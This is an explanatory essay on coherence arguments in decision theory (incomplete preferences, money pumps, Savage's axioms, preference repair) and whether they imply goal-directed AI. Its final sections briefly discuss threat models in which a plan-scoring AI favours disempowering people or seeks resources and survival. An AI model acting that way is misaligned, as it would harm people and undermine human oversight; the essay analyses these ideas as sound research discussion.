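Completeness allows only preference or exact indifference between two options. Thornley illustrates a third possibility, a preferential gap, with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg might not create one. The same person would be indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each, so an extra dollar in one pot would make them prefer that pot.

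We can't treat a gap in an agent's preferences as indifference without contradiction. *Why Not Subagents?*, another forum post, gives the example of an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant having equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other. But the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so no utility function fits its preferences.

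Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A+. Since it has no preference between B and either of the others, it may swap A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar.

But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A+, this rule forbids it to take A. It can keep the album, and it loses nothing by its own preferences.

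When the agent can always keep what it has, the rule doesn't make it refuse things it wants, so the agent has no reason to reject the rule on that ground. Suppose the agent holds H and would prefer X, but the rule forbids X because the agent once gave up something better, G. Then it prefers G to X and X to H, so if its strict preferences are transitive, it also prefers G to H. But then the rule would have stopped it from ending up with H. Thornley proves the same for decisions in which the agent can't just keep what it has, as long as it knows which choices are coming and can predict what it will do.

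Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that wherever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and that he didn't expect the agent to object. He said this supplied the missing completeness, and that combining it with Wald's theorem produced a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that an agent with a gap in its preferences can object by following the rule, since having no preference between two things doesn't oblige it to swap them.

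Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock. He said that a rock has no preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and nobody can exploit it, but that this hardly refutes coherence theorems. He asked for a concrete example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't look like a maximiser and isn't dominated. Thornley pointed out that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. As an example, he offered an agent as powerful as you like whose options include A+, A and B. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do, and added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money.

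The rule can still let the agent miss a sure gain. Suppose the agent starts with the egg alone and can swap it for the album, and then the album for the egg with a dollar. If it refuses the first swap, it misses a free dollar. The rule allows this because the agent never turned down the egg with a dollar. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a more demanding rule, under which the agent compares whole plans and not just the options in front of it. Keeping the egg is worse than making both swaps, so the agent rejects that plan. Petersen aims for an agent that never accepts a sure loss and never forgoes a sure gain.

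### Do the gaps survive?

An agent that follows such a rule may look rather like a maximiser. One commenter conjectured that we could describe it as rolling a die to pick a utility function and then maximising that function for the rest of the game. One function ranks the album above the egg with or without the dollar, and another ranks the egg above the album either way. Neither function would lead the agent to trade A+ for B and then B for A.

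The gaps may also close as the agent's history gets longer. Once it has traded the egg and a dollar for the album, it can never trade the album for the egg alone. If it remembers every option it has turned down, its past choices will settle more and more of its later ones. An agent that starts afresh with each new task would keep its gaps, and might choose the album over the egg and a dollar today and the egg over the album tomorrow. No single utility function explains both choices unless it distinguishes between the two days.

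Thornley accepts that an agent with one gap differs very little from a maximiser, but says that agents with many gaps may behave quite differently. He also grants that if we build the most powerful agent we can without understanding it well, we may well get something close to a maximiser. He disputes the further claim that an agent that does not start out as a maximiser will probably become one because of coherence arguments.

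Thornley is less confident about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to move up to B and another to reach A. If it knows about these offers in advance, it can avoid the loss by taking A at the start. It will even pay a penny to do so, since that is cheaper than reaching A later for two. Yet it might have chosen C if nobody were going to offer it the upgrades. So it is paying to avoid offers that it would accept, which Thornley is inclined to call irrational, though not dominated. He also now doubts that we should assume an AI knows which offers are coming, and without that assumption the agent does lose its two pennies. So there may be more pressure on an AI to have transitive preferences than complete ones.

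### Should an agent care what it turned down?

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump for completeness doesn't force anyone to lose money. The agent might stop at the album, so an exploiter couldn't rely on the pump for profit. But he rejects rules like Thornley's, because he thinks that only the options still available should guide a choice. Once the agent has traded away the egg with a dollar, that option is gone, and refusing the egg alone because of it is like finishing a bad meal because you have paid for it.

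Without such a rule, the agent can still protect itself by cautiously refusing the first swap, which might lead to something worse than what it has and can't lead to anything it prefers. Gustafsson's next money pump exploits this caution. In a version using our example, the agent starts with the egg and $2 and receives up to four offers. It knows about all of them in advance, and the process ends if it accepts one.

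| Offer | If it accepts, it ends up with | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg and $1 | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | The egg alone | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | The album and $1 | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | The album alone | It keeps the egg and $2 |

The agent works backwards from the last offer, as anyone with foresight would:

1. At offer 4, it has a gap between the album and the egg with $2, so it might do either.
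2. At offer 3, declining might therefore leave it with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1. Declining can't lead to anything it prefers to the album and $1. So it would accept.
3. At offer 2, the choice is really between the egg alone and the album with $1. It has a gap between these too, so it might do either.
4. At offer 1, declining might therefore leave it with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and $1, and can't lead to anything it prefers. So it accepts.

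This time its caution forces it to pay a dollar. It keeps the egg, but it could have kept the egg and both dollars by declining every offer.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. An agent that has declined the album and $1 may not take the album alone, so at offer 4 it would keep the egg and $2. An agent that has declined the egg and $1 may not take the egg alone, so it would decline offer 2. Declining offer 1 therefore leads either to the egg and $2 or to the album and $1. Neither is worse than the egg and $1, so the agent has no reason to pay.

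Gustafsson considers a similar rule, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers not to. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this. But he finds it hard to see why departing from the plan at offer 4 would be irrational. By then the agent can no longer get the album and a dollar, and that possibility was its only reason to avoid the album alone.

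He may be right about rationality, but the prediction about AI depends on whether the agent loses money. An agent that follows Thornley's rule keeps its money, whether or not it can justify the rule at offer 4. Designers who want to stop the losses could give it the rule, and competitors would then gain nothing from the gaps in its preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes from Petersen's work that a rational agent need not look like an expected utility maximiser. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also rely on completeness, so if the pressure towards completeness is weak, his case for them is weaker too.

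Completeness is less demanding than it may sound. Gustafsson doesn't require an agent to store a ranking of every pair of options. An agent with a method for ranking any two options could have complete preferences without having considered most pairs, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

Another objection to gaps doesn't involve trading. Negative dominance is the principle that you should prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

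For example, suppose an agent wants free time and money but has no rate of exchange between them, so it prefers one option to another only if it expects more of both. It can have four hours off and $400 for certain, or toss a coin for ten hours off or $1,000. The coin toss gives it an expected five hours and $500, so the agent prefers it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent will have a preferential gap between what it gets and what it gave up, meaning it prefers neither.

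This is odd, but over a hundred tosses the agent would get roughly 500 hours and $50,000, compared with 400 hours and $40,000 from the certain option. It does well by its own standards, so neither its makers nor its competitors give it much reason to change.

### A coherent agent that accepts a sure loss

Thornley argues that an agent can avoid sure losses without being coherent. Conversely, *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1993) describes an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms but will exchange one act for another that is certain to turn out worse.

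The result requires infinitely many states. If a lottery draws a positive whole number and every number is equally likely, each number must have a probability of zero, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. Yet the lottery will certainly draw a number. Savage's framework allows probabilities like these.

Suppose a ticket in this lottery gives its holder a utility of 1/n if the number n comes up. The ticket is better than nothing whichever number comes up. But the first thousand numbers together have a probability of zero, and the ticket is worth less than 1/1,000 for every later number, so its expected utility is less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning with the first million numbers shows that it is less than one millionth, and so on, so it can only be zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between the ticket and nothing, and would give the ticket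 away.

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a 2026 forum post, proves that if the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms is indifferent between some act and another that is at least as good in every state and strictly better across an event with positive probability. For larger infinite sets of states, the proof needs an additional assumption from set theory. According to the post, this is not a money pump, because whether anyone could exploit the indifference depends on further assumptions about trade.

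The most common way to avoid the problem is to require countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their individual probabilities. This rules out the lottery above, because zeros add up to zero. (Wakker (1993) notes that students usually learn only about countably additive probabilities, and that some familiar results about them don't hold in Savage's setting.) *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists other solutions, such as restricting the possible acts or adding an axiom that the agent must prefer an act that is better in every state.

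Wakker shows that the problem never arises for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, so it is unlikely to affect a real machine. But if Savage's axioms don't by themselves guarantee that an agent will avoid sure losses, then avoiding sure losses can't be the whole reason to accept them.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales breaks the whole argument about AI into three premises and rejects all of them: an agent that violates any of the axioms is exploitable, advanced AI won't be exploitable, and it is informative to learn that an AI behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

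The first premise fails because of continuity. Take an agent that prefers five dollars to one dollar, but would rather have one dollar for certain than accept any risk of a broken leg, however small, for a chance at five. If it holds a gamble that pays five dollars but carries a small risk of a broken leg, it will pay a cent to exchange the gamble for a certain five dollars. It will pay the same cent whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but the agent gets something for its money, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. (Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for his purposes, because he wants only to model how an AI behaves. Thornley disagrees.)

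The case for the second premise is that people will work hard to make AI systems capable, less capable systems will fall out of use, and AI itself will help with the improvements. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these pressures should remove that weakness. Bales accepts that this argument has some force, but he doubts that the pressures would make a system fully immune to exploitation.

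Company boards are under heavy competitive pressure, and many decide by majority vote. Like the three-part fruit trader, such a board can end up with circular preferences. Companies have kept majority voting, which suggests either that these circles rarely do them much harm or that voting has benefits that make up for it. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent may draw finer distinctions between outcomes, and so have more preferences that could conflict.

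He then compares the benefits of immunity with its drawbacks. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm. To exploit an AI's circular preferences over some rare mineral, for instance, someone would have to know about them, want to exploit them and have the mineral. Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't protect an AI from fraud, threats or better-informed investors, which is how people usually take advantage of one another.

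The effort used to make an AI's preferences consistent could instead go into something more useful, such as teaching it about financial markets. Exact maximisation can also require an impossible amount of computation, because each yes-or-no fact an agent considers doubles the number of possible states. A coarser description of the world can make the calculation manageable, but it leaves out details that might matter. And an AI that reforms its successor's preferences may have to give up something it wants, as in the case of A, B and C. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits.

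He rejects the third premise because, as Shah argued, any behaviour maximises some utility function. To learn anything from the model, we would need independent reasons to expect some utility functions and not others, such as evidence that AI systems tend to have simple ones.

Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument survives. Pressure against exploitation probably does push AI systems to behave more like maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them. AI Impacts holds a similar view, that there is generally an incentive towards coherence but it may often be too weak to matter. An AI that buys fruit from people every day would probably stop having circular preferences between apples, pears and quinces, but it could keep circular preferences between things that nobody ever offers it.

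## Does becoming more coherent change what an agent is likely to do?

Becoming more coherent can change what an agent is likely to do, even though a coherent agent could do anything. The rules of basketball allow short people to play professionally, but anyone who learns that a stranger plays professionally should expect the stranger to be tall. Grace argues that Shah overlooks this difference between what is possible and what is likely. If every behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, that shows only that coherence by itself never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero, which she describes as "hardly saying anything".

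### Implication and probability

Let B be some behaviour and C the fact that an agent is coherent. Learning C tells us something about B whenever P(B | C) differs from P(B). By Bayes' theorem,

P(B | C) / P(B) = P(C | B) / P(C).

If coherence makes a behaviour half as likely, then seeing the behaviour makes it half as likely that the agent is coherent.

Grace anticipates the reply that if every agent fits some utility function, then every agent is coherent, and learning that a particular agent is coherent can't change any probabilities. In the formula, P(C) is 1, so P(B | C) equals P(B). The reply is correct if an agent counts as coherent whenever some preferences would fit its policy. But if the agent's own preferences and credences have to fit, some agents are incoherent, so P(C) is less than 1 and learning that an agent is coherent can be informative.

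Shah replied in a comment on Grace's post that she had mistaken his target. He was arguing against the claim that intelligence logically implies caring about something. He thinks the coherence argument works if we assume from the start that the agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. He also didn't expect his post to change anyone's estimate of the chance of goal-directed AI by much, unless they had based an estimate of 99% on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem alone.

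Part of the trouble came from the word "imply", which Shah's title originally used where it now has "entail". An early reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, preserves the old wording. The reply calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Rob Bensinger, another commenter under Grace's post, pointed out that "imply" in everyday English is usually about probability, and suggested "entail" for the logical claim. Grace later summarised the dispute for AI Impacts, concluding that pressure towards coherence probably does affect what agents do, and Shah said the summary looked good to him.

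So they largely agree that coherence could change probabilities. Whether it does in a given case depends on which preferences coherent agents are likely to have:

P(B | C) = Σ P(u | C) × P(B | u),

where u runs over the utility functions a coherent agent might have (leaving differences in credences aside). The axioms don't supply the probabilities P(u | C), so we have to get them from somewhere else.

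### Random preferences over histories

Suppose a robot twitches left or right T times, so there are 2ᵀ possible histories, and we know nothing about its preferences. We model this ignorance by drawing each history's utility independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The robot carries out whichever history has the highest utility.

No history has an advantage over any other, so each is equally likely to rank highest. The probability of each history is therefore 1/2ᵀ, as if the robot had flipped a fair coin before each twitch. With three twitches, each of the eight histories has a probability of 1/8. Seeing the first twitches doesn't help us predict the rest. For example, two of the eight histories begin with two left twitches, and the third twitch is left in one and right in the other.

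A second run might distinguish this robot from a coin-flipper. If someone resets it after three twitches, and its utilities depend only on the current run, it will make the same three twitches again. A coin-flipper has a one in eight chance of repeating itself. But if the robot's utilities depend on everything that has ever happened, as in Shah's construction, the two runs form a single history of six twitches. There are 64 such histories, all equally likely to be best, so the robot again looks like a coin-flipper.

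Learning that a robot is coherent could still change our predictions if other robots behave differently. Suppose half of all robots are coherent and have random utilities over histories. The other half have jammed motors and always twitch left, whatever they want. The probability that a robot picked at random twitches left three times is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.56. If we learn that the robot is coherent, the probability drops to 0.125. We then know that its motors aren't jammed, but we still can't predict its next twitch.

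### Random preferences over final positions

Now suppose the robot moves one step in the direction of each twitch and cares only about where it ends up. After two twitches it can be two steps to the left, back at the start or two steps to the right. We assign each position an independent random utility, so each has a one in three chance of being the best. If the robot wants to end at the start, it can twitch left and then right, or right and then left, and we suppose it picks between these at random.

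| Twitches | Coin-flipper | Coherent, random utility for each history | Coherent, random utility for each final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Left, right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Right, left | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Right, right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

All four histories are still possible, but their probabilities have changed. We can now predict the second twitch from the first better than chance. After a left twitch, another left twitch has a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

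The difference increases with the number of twitches. After ten twitches there are eleven possible final positions, so a coherent robot of this kind has a 1/11 chance of twitching left every time. That is about 93 times the chance for a coin-flipper, which is 1 in 1,024. A coin-flipper ends where it began in about 25% of runs, and the coherent robot does so in about 9%.

This result depends on how likely different preferences are, as well as on limiting utility to final positions. Suppose a robot twitches twice, and its favourite final position is the start with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4. Then each of the four histories has a probability of 1/4, and the coherent robot looks like a coin-flipper again. This happens whenever each position's probability of being the favourite equals the share of histories that lead to it.

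Giving every position the same chance is one way to express ignorance, but real agents get their preferences from somewhere. Shah's condition that the agent probably cares about simple things is an assumption of this kind. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make a different one, and prove that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power. (Shah is one of the colleagues.)

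### A price for red balls

Grace is mainly interested in agents that become coherent. Such an agent already has preferences of some kind, so we can ask what they are likely to turn into. Her example is a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls when they cost between ten and fifteen blue balls.

Suppose this creature will sell a red ball for 10 blue balls and buy one for 15. It starts with one red ball and 100 blue. It sells the red ball and has 110 blue, then buys a red ball back and has 95. It has lost 5 blue balls, and after ten rounds it will have lost 50.

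Grace expects a creature like this to settle on a single rate, such as 12 blue balls for a red one. It would then refuse both trades, because it values a red ball at more than the 10 blue balls it would get by selling and less than the 15 it would give up by buying. Other rates would have different effects.

| Value of a red ball in blue balls | Sells for 10? | Buys for 15? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
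| 8 | Yes | No | Sells its red ball and stops |
| 12 | No | No | Keeps what it has |
| 18 | No | Yes | Buys red balls until it can't afford another |

No single exchange rate would lead the creature to make both trades, since a red ball would have to be worth at most 10 blue balls and at least 15. So if the creature ends up caring only about how many balls it has, and values them at a fixed rate, it can't go on losing 5 blue balls a round. But we can't tell from this which row of the table it will end up in.

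A coherent creature could also care about something besides balls. Suppose that 99% of reforms lead to a single rate, and the other 1% lead to a taste for the trades themselves, strong enough to make a round worth 5 blue balls. If the same two offers keep coming, the probability of seeing the losing cycle falls from 1 before the reform to 0.01 after it. So Shah is right that coherence doesn't rule the cycle out, and Grace is right that becoming coherent changes what we should expect.

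Someone who sees the cycle can also estimate whether the creature has reformed. If half of all such creatures have reformed, the probability that this one has is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.5), or about 1%. So it will usually be wrong to explain the cycle by supposing that the creature enjoys it, although that explanation is always available.

The 1% figure is an assumption about how reforms turn out, and nothing in the axioms supports it. If 60% of reforms led to a taste for trading, the probability of the cycle would fall only to 0.6. If all of them did, becoming coherent would make no visible difference. Coherence implies only that the creature can't keep both prices while caring only about balls. Grace recognises that where a creature ends up depends on what its preferences consist of, how it detects problems and how it resolves them. In a footnote about how it should correct itself, she adds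 that there may be little more to say than that the outcome will depend on its design.

### Will a reformed agent resemble its old self?

Grace still thinks we can say something general, and offers several hypotheses she finds plausible at first sight. The first is that agents that become more coherent will tend to resemble their former selves, but with less conflict. She thinks the creature with the red balls is more likely to value them at 12 blue balls than to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue choices, red squares, or a dolphin ride.

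The hypothesis fits the single rate of 12 well. Suppose that prices are spread evenly between 0 and 30. Before the reform, the creature buys a ball at any price up to 15 and sells one for 10 or more. Afterwards, it buys at any price up to 12 and sells for 12 or more. Its answer changes for only 10% of offers to sell it a ball and about 7% of offers to buy one. But someone exploiting the creature makes only offers that it ought to refuse, so that person sees its behaviour change completely.

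When there are more kinds of object, an agent may have many ways to remove a conflict between its preferences. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a forum post from October 2024, treats repairing inconsistent preferences as a mathematical problem. It represents preferences as a diagram, with an arrow from one option to another if the agent prefers the first. Consistent preferences form a ranking, with one arrow between each pair of options and no circles. One method of repair finds the rankings that require adding or removing the fewest arrows.

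The fruit trader's three preferences form a cycle. Reversing any one of them gives a consistent ranking, so there are three equally small ways to make the preferences coherent. If the trader starts with an apple and gets the same three offers as before, its behaviour depends on which preference was reversed.

| Repaired ranking, best first | Preference it reverses | What the trader does |
|---|---|---|
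| Apple, pear, quince | Quince over apple | Keeps the apple |
| Pear, quince, apple | Apple over pear | Pays for a quince, then for a pear, and stops |
| Quince, apple, pear | Pear over quince | Pays for a quince and stops |

Each of the trader's old preferences survives in two of the three repairs. If the repairs are equally likely, the probability that the trader would pay for a particular swap when offered it falls from 1 to 2/3, while the probability that it would complete the whole circle of swaps falls from 1 to 0. So we can be much surer that the trader will stop going round the circle than about which fruit it will be holding.

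The post's author calls the number of repairs tied for smallest the "confusion" of a set of preferences. Averaged over every possible pattern of arrows, confusion was about 2.6 for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. In a sample of patterns with seven options, it averaged about 36. Only about 10% of the patterns with five options had a single smallest repair. These averages probably overstate the difficulty for a reasonably competent agent, because they weight every pattern equally, however muddled. They include the pattern of an agent with no preferences, for which all 120 rankings of five options are equally close.

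An agent's preferences can have many possible repairs that each leave them nearly unchanged. Suppose an agent has ten separate groups of three options. It prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second, and so on, but its preferences within each group run in a circle. Reversing any one of the three preferences in a group breaks the circle, so the agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equally small repairs. Each repair reverses its preference in only ten of the 435 pairs of options, so the repaired agent would agree with its old self about nearly 98% of pairs, whichever repair it chose.

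The author also proves that if an agent prefers every option in one set to every option outside it, all the smallest repairs preserve this. For example, if someone prefers any fruit to any vegetable but has incoherent preferences among the fruits and among the vegetables, the repairs will still rank every fruit above every vegetable.

But becoming coherent can reverse a preference that seems perfectly clear. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to both cherries and dates, cherries and dates to apples, and cherries to dates. Reversing only the preference for apples over bananas makes the agent coherent, with the ranking banana, cherry, date, apple. Keeping apples above bananas would require reversing at least two other preferences, one involving cherries and one involving dates. The reformed agent keeps five of its six original preferences, but anyone who had only seen it choose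 between apples and bananas would think it had changed its mind entirely.

### Different methods of repair

Other methods can give different results. HodgeRank, which the post discusses, gives each option a number so that the differences between the numbers match the agent's original comparisons as closely as possible, as measured by the sum of squared errors. If the fruit trader's three preferences are equally strong, all three fruits get the same number, so the trader becomes indifferent between them and won't pay for any swap.

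Suppose instead that the trader would pay three cents to have an apple instead of a pear, two cents to have a pear instead of a quince, and one cent to have a quince instead of an apple. These amounts add up to six cents around the circle, but if the trader's values were consistent they would add up to zero. HodgeRank removes the excess by subtracting two cents from each comparison. An apple is then worth one cent more than a pear or a quince, and those two are worth the same. The method of changing the fewest arrows ignores the strength of the preferences and would still allow any of the three fruits to come first.

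HodgeRank is also much quicker to compute. Finding the smallest change to the arrows is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large set of options. An agent with thousands of preferences might therefore have to settle for a repair that is easy to find, which may not be the closest to its earlier preferences.

Another post, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, notes that the right repair depends on how one measures distance from the original preferences. Both methods start from the aim of staying close to those preferences, so they show what would follow if Grace's first hypothesis were true, but they are poor evidence that real agents will reform in the way she expects.

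They also leave out much of what the axioms cover. The 2024 post found no satisfactory way to repair inconsistent preferences over lotteries. Comparing outcomes in pairs can't capture someone who prefers one prize to another at some odds but not at others, and a complete list of preferences between lotteries could be infinitely long. The only examples of such preferences being repaired come from people.

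### How people revise their choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave laboratory participants an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had said they wanted to follow, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the axiom.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, use a similar procedure to measure people's attitudes to risk. Because they suspect that participants' first choices may contain mistakes, they point out any that are inconsistent with their axioms and let the participants choose again. Earlier evidence was less favourable to the axioms. In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people often kept violating them even after hearing the arguments in their favour.

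The newer results fit Grace's first hypothesis fairly well, since a person who changes a few choices between lotteries remains much the same person. But the experiments made this kind of change easy. The researchers had already decided what counted as an inconsistency, and they offered people a chance to revise their choices, not to develop a new taste. A machine that modifies itself may have more freedom in how it becomes coherent.

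Even in people, coherence doesn't determine which choice will change. In the earlier example about millions of dollars, most people play safe in the first choice and take the risk in the second. They can become consistent by changing either answer, so that they play safe both times or take the risk both times. If we learn only that someone has become coherent, we can predict that their two answers will match, but not whether they will now turn down the certain million.

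### When reform changes little

An agent can become coherent without changing its behaviour. The creature with the red balls might come to enjoy owning one on Tuesdays. If it values this at 5 blue balls or more, it can coherently buy a red ball for 15 every Tuesday and sell it for 10 every Wednesday. It is in effect renting the red ball, and it still loses 5 blue balls every week. Behaviour may also stay the same because the old conflict never affected the agent's choices. If red balls always cost 20, the creature won't buy one before or after it becomes coherent.

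A reform can also make an agent less active. The creature that settled on a rate of 12 used to trade all day with anyone who offered it 10 and asked for 15, and now it does nothing. (The couple arguing in their parked car would do the opposite.)

Correcting beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose Alex, the creature twitching on the ground, wants to reach some shade, either to its left or to its right, and has the strength for only one trip. Its credences are 0.6 that the shade is on the left and 0.6 that it is on the right. Reaching the shade has a value of 10, and the effort of a trip has a value of −5.5. Going left therefore seems to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 5.5 = 0.5, and Alex sets off. If it then satisfies the laws of probability by changing both credences to 0.5, a trip is worth 0.5 × 10 − 5.5 = −0.5, and it stays where it is. If it instead satisfies them by keeping 0.6 for the left and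 reducing the right to 0.4, it still goes left.

Agents may also become only partly coherent. The creature might narrow its range of prices, so that it sells for 11 and buys for 14. It would then refuse the old offers, but an exploiter who found the new prices could still take 3 blue balls from it each round. A commenter under Grace's post suggested that an agent might add a simple fix for one money pump instead of becoming coherent, since coherence sounds demanding. For instance, the creature could refuse to buy a red ball on the same day that it has sold one, though the exploiter could still sell the ball back the next day.

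A partial reform can even create a loss. The fruit trader that refuses every swap out of habit loses nothing. Suppose it notices that this habit keeps it from getting fruit it prefers, and drops the habit without examining its preferences. Its acts now match its preferences, so it is more coherent in that respect. But if someone offers it the three swaps in turn and it judges each one separately, the probability that it pays three cents to get its own apple back rises from 0 to 1.

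## Does a more coherent agent pursue goals more strongly?

An agent that already has goals will probably pursue them more strongly as it becomes more coherent, because it spends less effort working against itself. But coherence doesn't give goals to an agent that has none. Grace and Shah came to agree on roughly this. Anyone who argues that all intelligent machines will pursue goals therefore needs a further premise. The main candidates are that a machine's preferences will be simple, that they will be typical of possible preferences, and that its training will make it care about outcomes.

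### Wasted effort

Grace argues that an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it has less effect on the world than one that picks a side. She gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. Suppose they cross a desert at 60 kilometres an hour, with one driving north for an hour and then the other driving east for an hour. After ten hours they are 300 kilometres north and 300 kilometres east of their starting point, which is about 424 kilometres away. Either of them driving alone would have ended up 600 kilometres away. If they had wanted to go in opposite directions, they would be back where they started.

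Her other example is a company that cycles through three chief executives who disagree about everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. This can waste money even if no executive sabotages another. If one buys ten looms and the next sells them at a loss, the company ends up with no textile business and less money than it started with, whereas a single plan would have left it with either the looms or the money.

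Goal-directedness is about making certain outcomes more likely, and an agent can do that by refusing trades. The creature with the red balls is therefore not a counterexample, even though it stopped trading once it settled on an exchange rate. It now keeps the 50 blue balls it would previously have lost over ten rounds.

The argument compares an agent with its former self and assumes that its goals have stayed roughly the same. Grace points out that a creature could resolve its conflict by wanting a dolphin ride instead. In a world with many balls and no dolphins, it might then achieve much less than before, despite being more coherent. She still expects goal-directedness to increase in general, because she thinks most reforms will remove the waste and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

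She also thinks that reform will rarely produce an agent like Shah's twitching robot, or one that is indifferent to everything. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. A more coherent version of a system that cares about clicks would be shrewder about getting clicks. (Someone could still build a twitching robot on purpose.)

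This seems right about the twitching robot. Nothing in a muddled preference for clicks leads to a preference for one exact sequence of twitches. Indifference is easier to reach. HodgeRank, one of the repair methods in the previous section, gave all three of the fruit trader's fruits the same value, so the trader became coherent by ceasing to pursue any of them.

Pursuing goals more strongly also doesn't require pursuing one thing without limit. A commenter under Grace's post noted that people have several goals that they can't maximise together, and often settle for less of each than they could get. Obsession and addiction direct behaviour very strongly, but they haven't become dominant among intelligent animals. All of this is consistent with the axioms. For example, an agent can coherently stop at nine apples if it values the tenth less than the effort of picking it.

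Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence favours goal-directedness, and so at least weakly favours risk, but that nobody knows how strong the pressure is.

### Weak goals and strong goals

In the comments under her post, Grace suggested a distinction that resolved much of her disagreement with Shah. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. A creature that twitches because of brief, conflicting urges weakly has goals, and it might reform into one that systematically satisfies some of those urges. A robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator has no urges, so it has no basis for such a reform.

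Grace then restated the argument about AI in these terms:

1. People will build superintelligent machines.
2. These machines will weakly have goals.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and so to have goals strongly.
4. So people will build superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

Grace had always taken coherence arguments to be about step 3, so Shah's title had sounded to her like a denial of that step. She asked him whether he was disputing only step 2, and he said that was basically right. In her later summary for AI Impacts, she wrote that there is pressure towards goal-directedness "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

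They also agreed that step 3 might be weak. The pressure probably disappears for an agent with no goals. It might become substantial as soon as an agent has the slightest goal, or it might matter only for agents that are already nearly maximisers.

Shah thought Step 2 was a fair assumption on balance, but that it depended on how people build the machine. He doubted that a superintelligent expert system, a program that traditionally answers questions by applying stored rules, would care about anything. He also questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did. In an earlier discussion, he gave Google Maps as an example of a program that makes plans without seeking resources or protecting itself.

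A reviewer of Shah's 2018 post replied that Google Maps plans only within a map that people have given it, whereas a generally intelligent machine would build its own model of the world, and any good model would show that resources and survival are useful. The reviewer also thought it mattered little whether the machine or a person carried out the plan, because a person who follows a plan they can't understand is just an extension of the machine. This is a good reason to worry about plans that people can't understand, but a machine can know that resources are useful for reaching a goal without having that goal.

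Shah later suggested dropping the term "goal-directed" and asking how a system chooses what to do. The dangerous kind of system considers many plans, predicts their consequences and carries out the plan that scores highest on some measure. If disempowering people would raise the score, it will favour plans that disempower them. A system that only predicted the consequences of plans and explained them to people would be useful without being dangerous in this way. Shah accepted that such systems could be more or less coherent, but he didn't think their coherence had much to do with whether they would take over the world.

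Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* lists several conditions that might produce goal-directedness when added to expected utility maximisation. One is that the agent can turn extra resources into extra utility. Another is that its reward function is simple, or typical. It might also be enough that nobody has specifically optimised the agent away from having goals.

### Simple goals

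Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (December 2019), an early reply to Shah, defines goal-directedness in terms of simplicity. Fernandez agrees that every system maximises some utility function, but asks when it is worth thinking of a system that way. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser.

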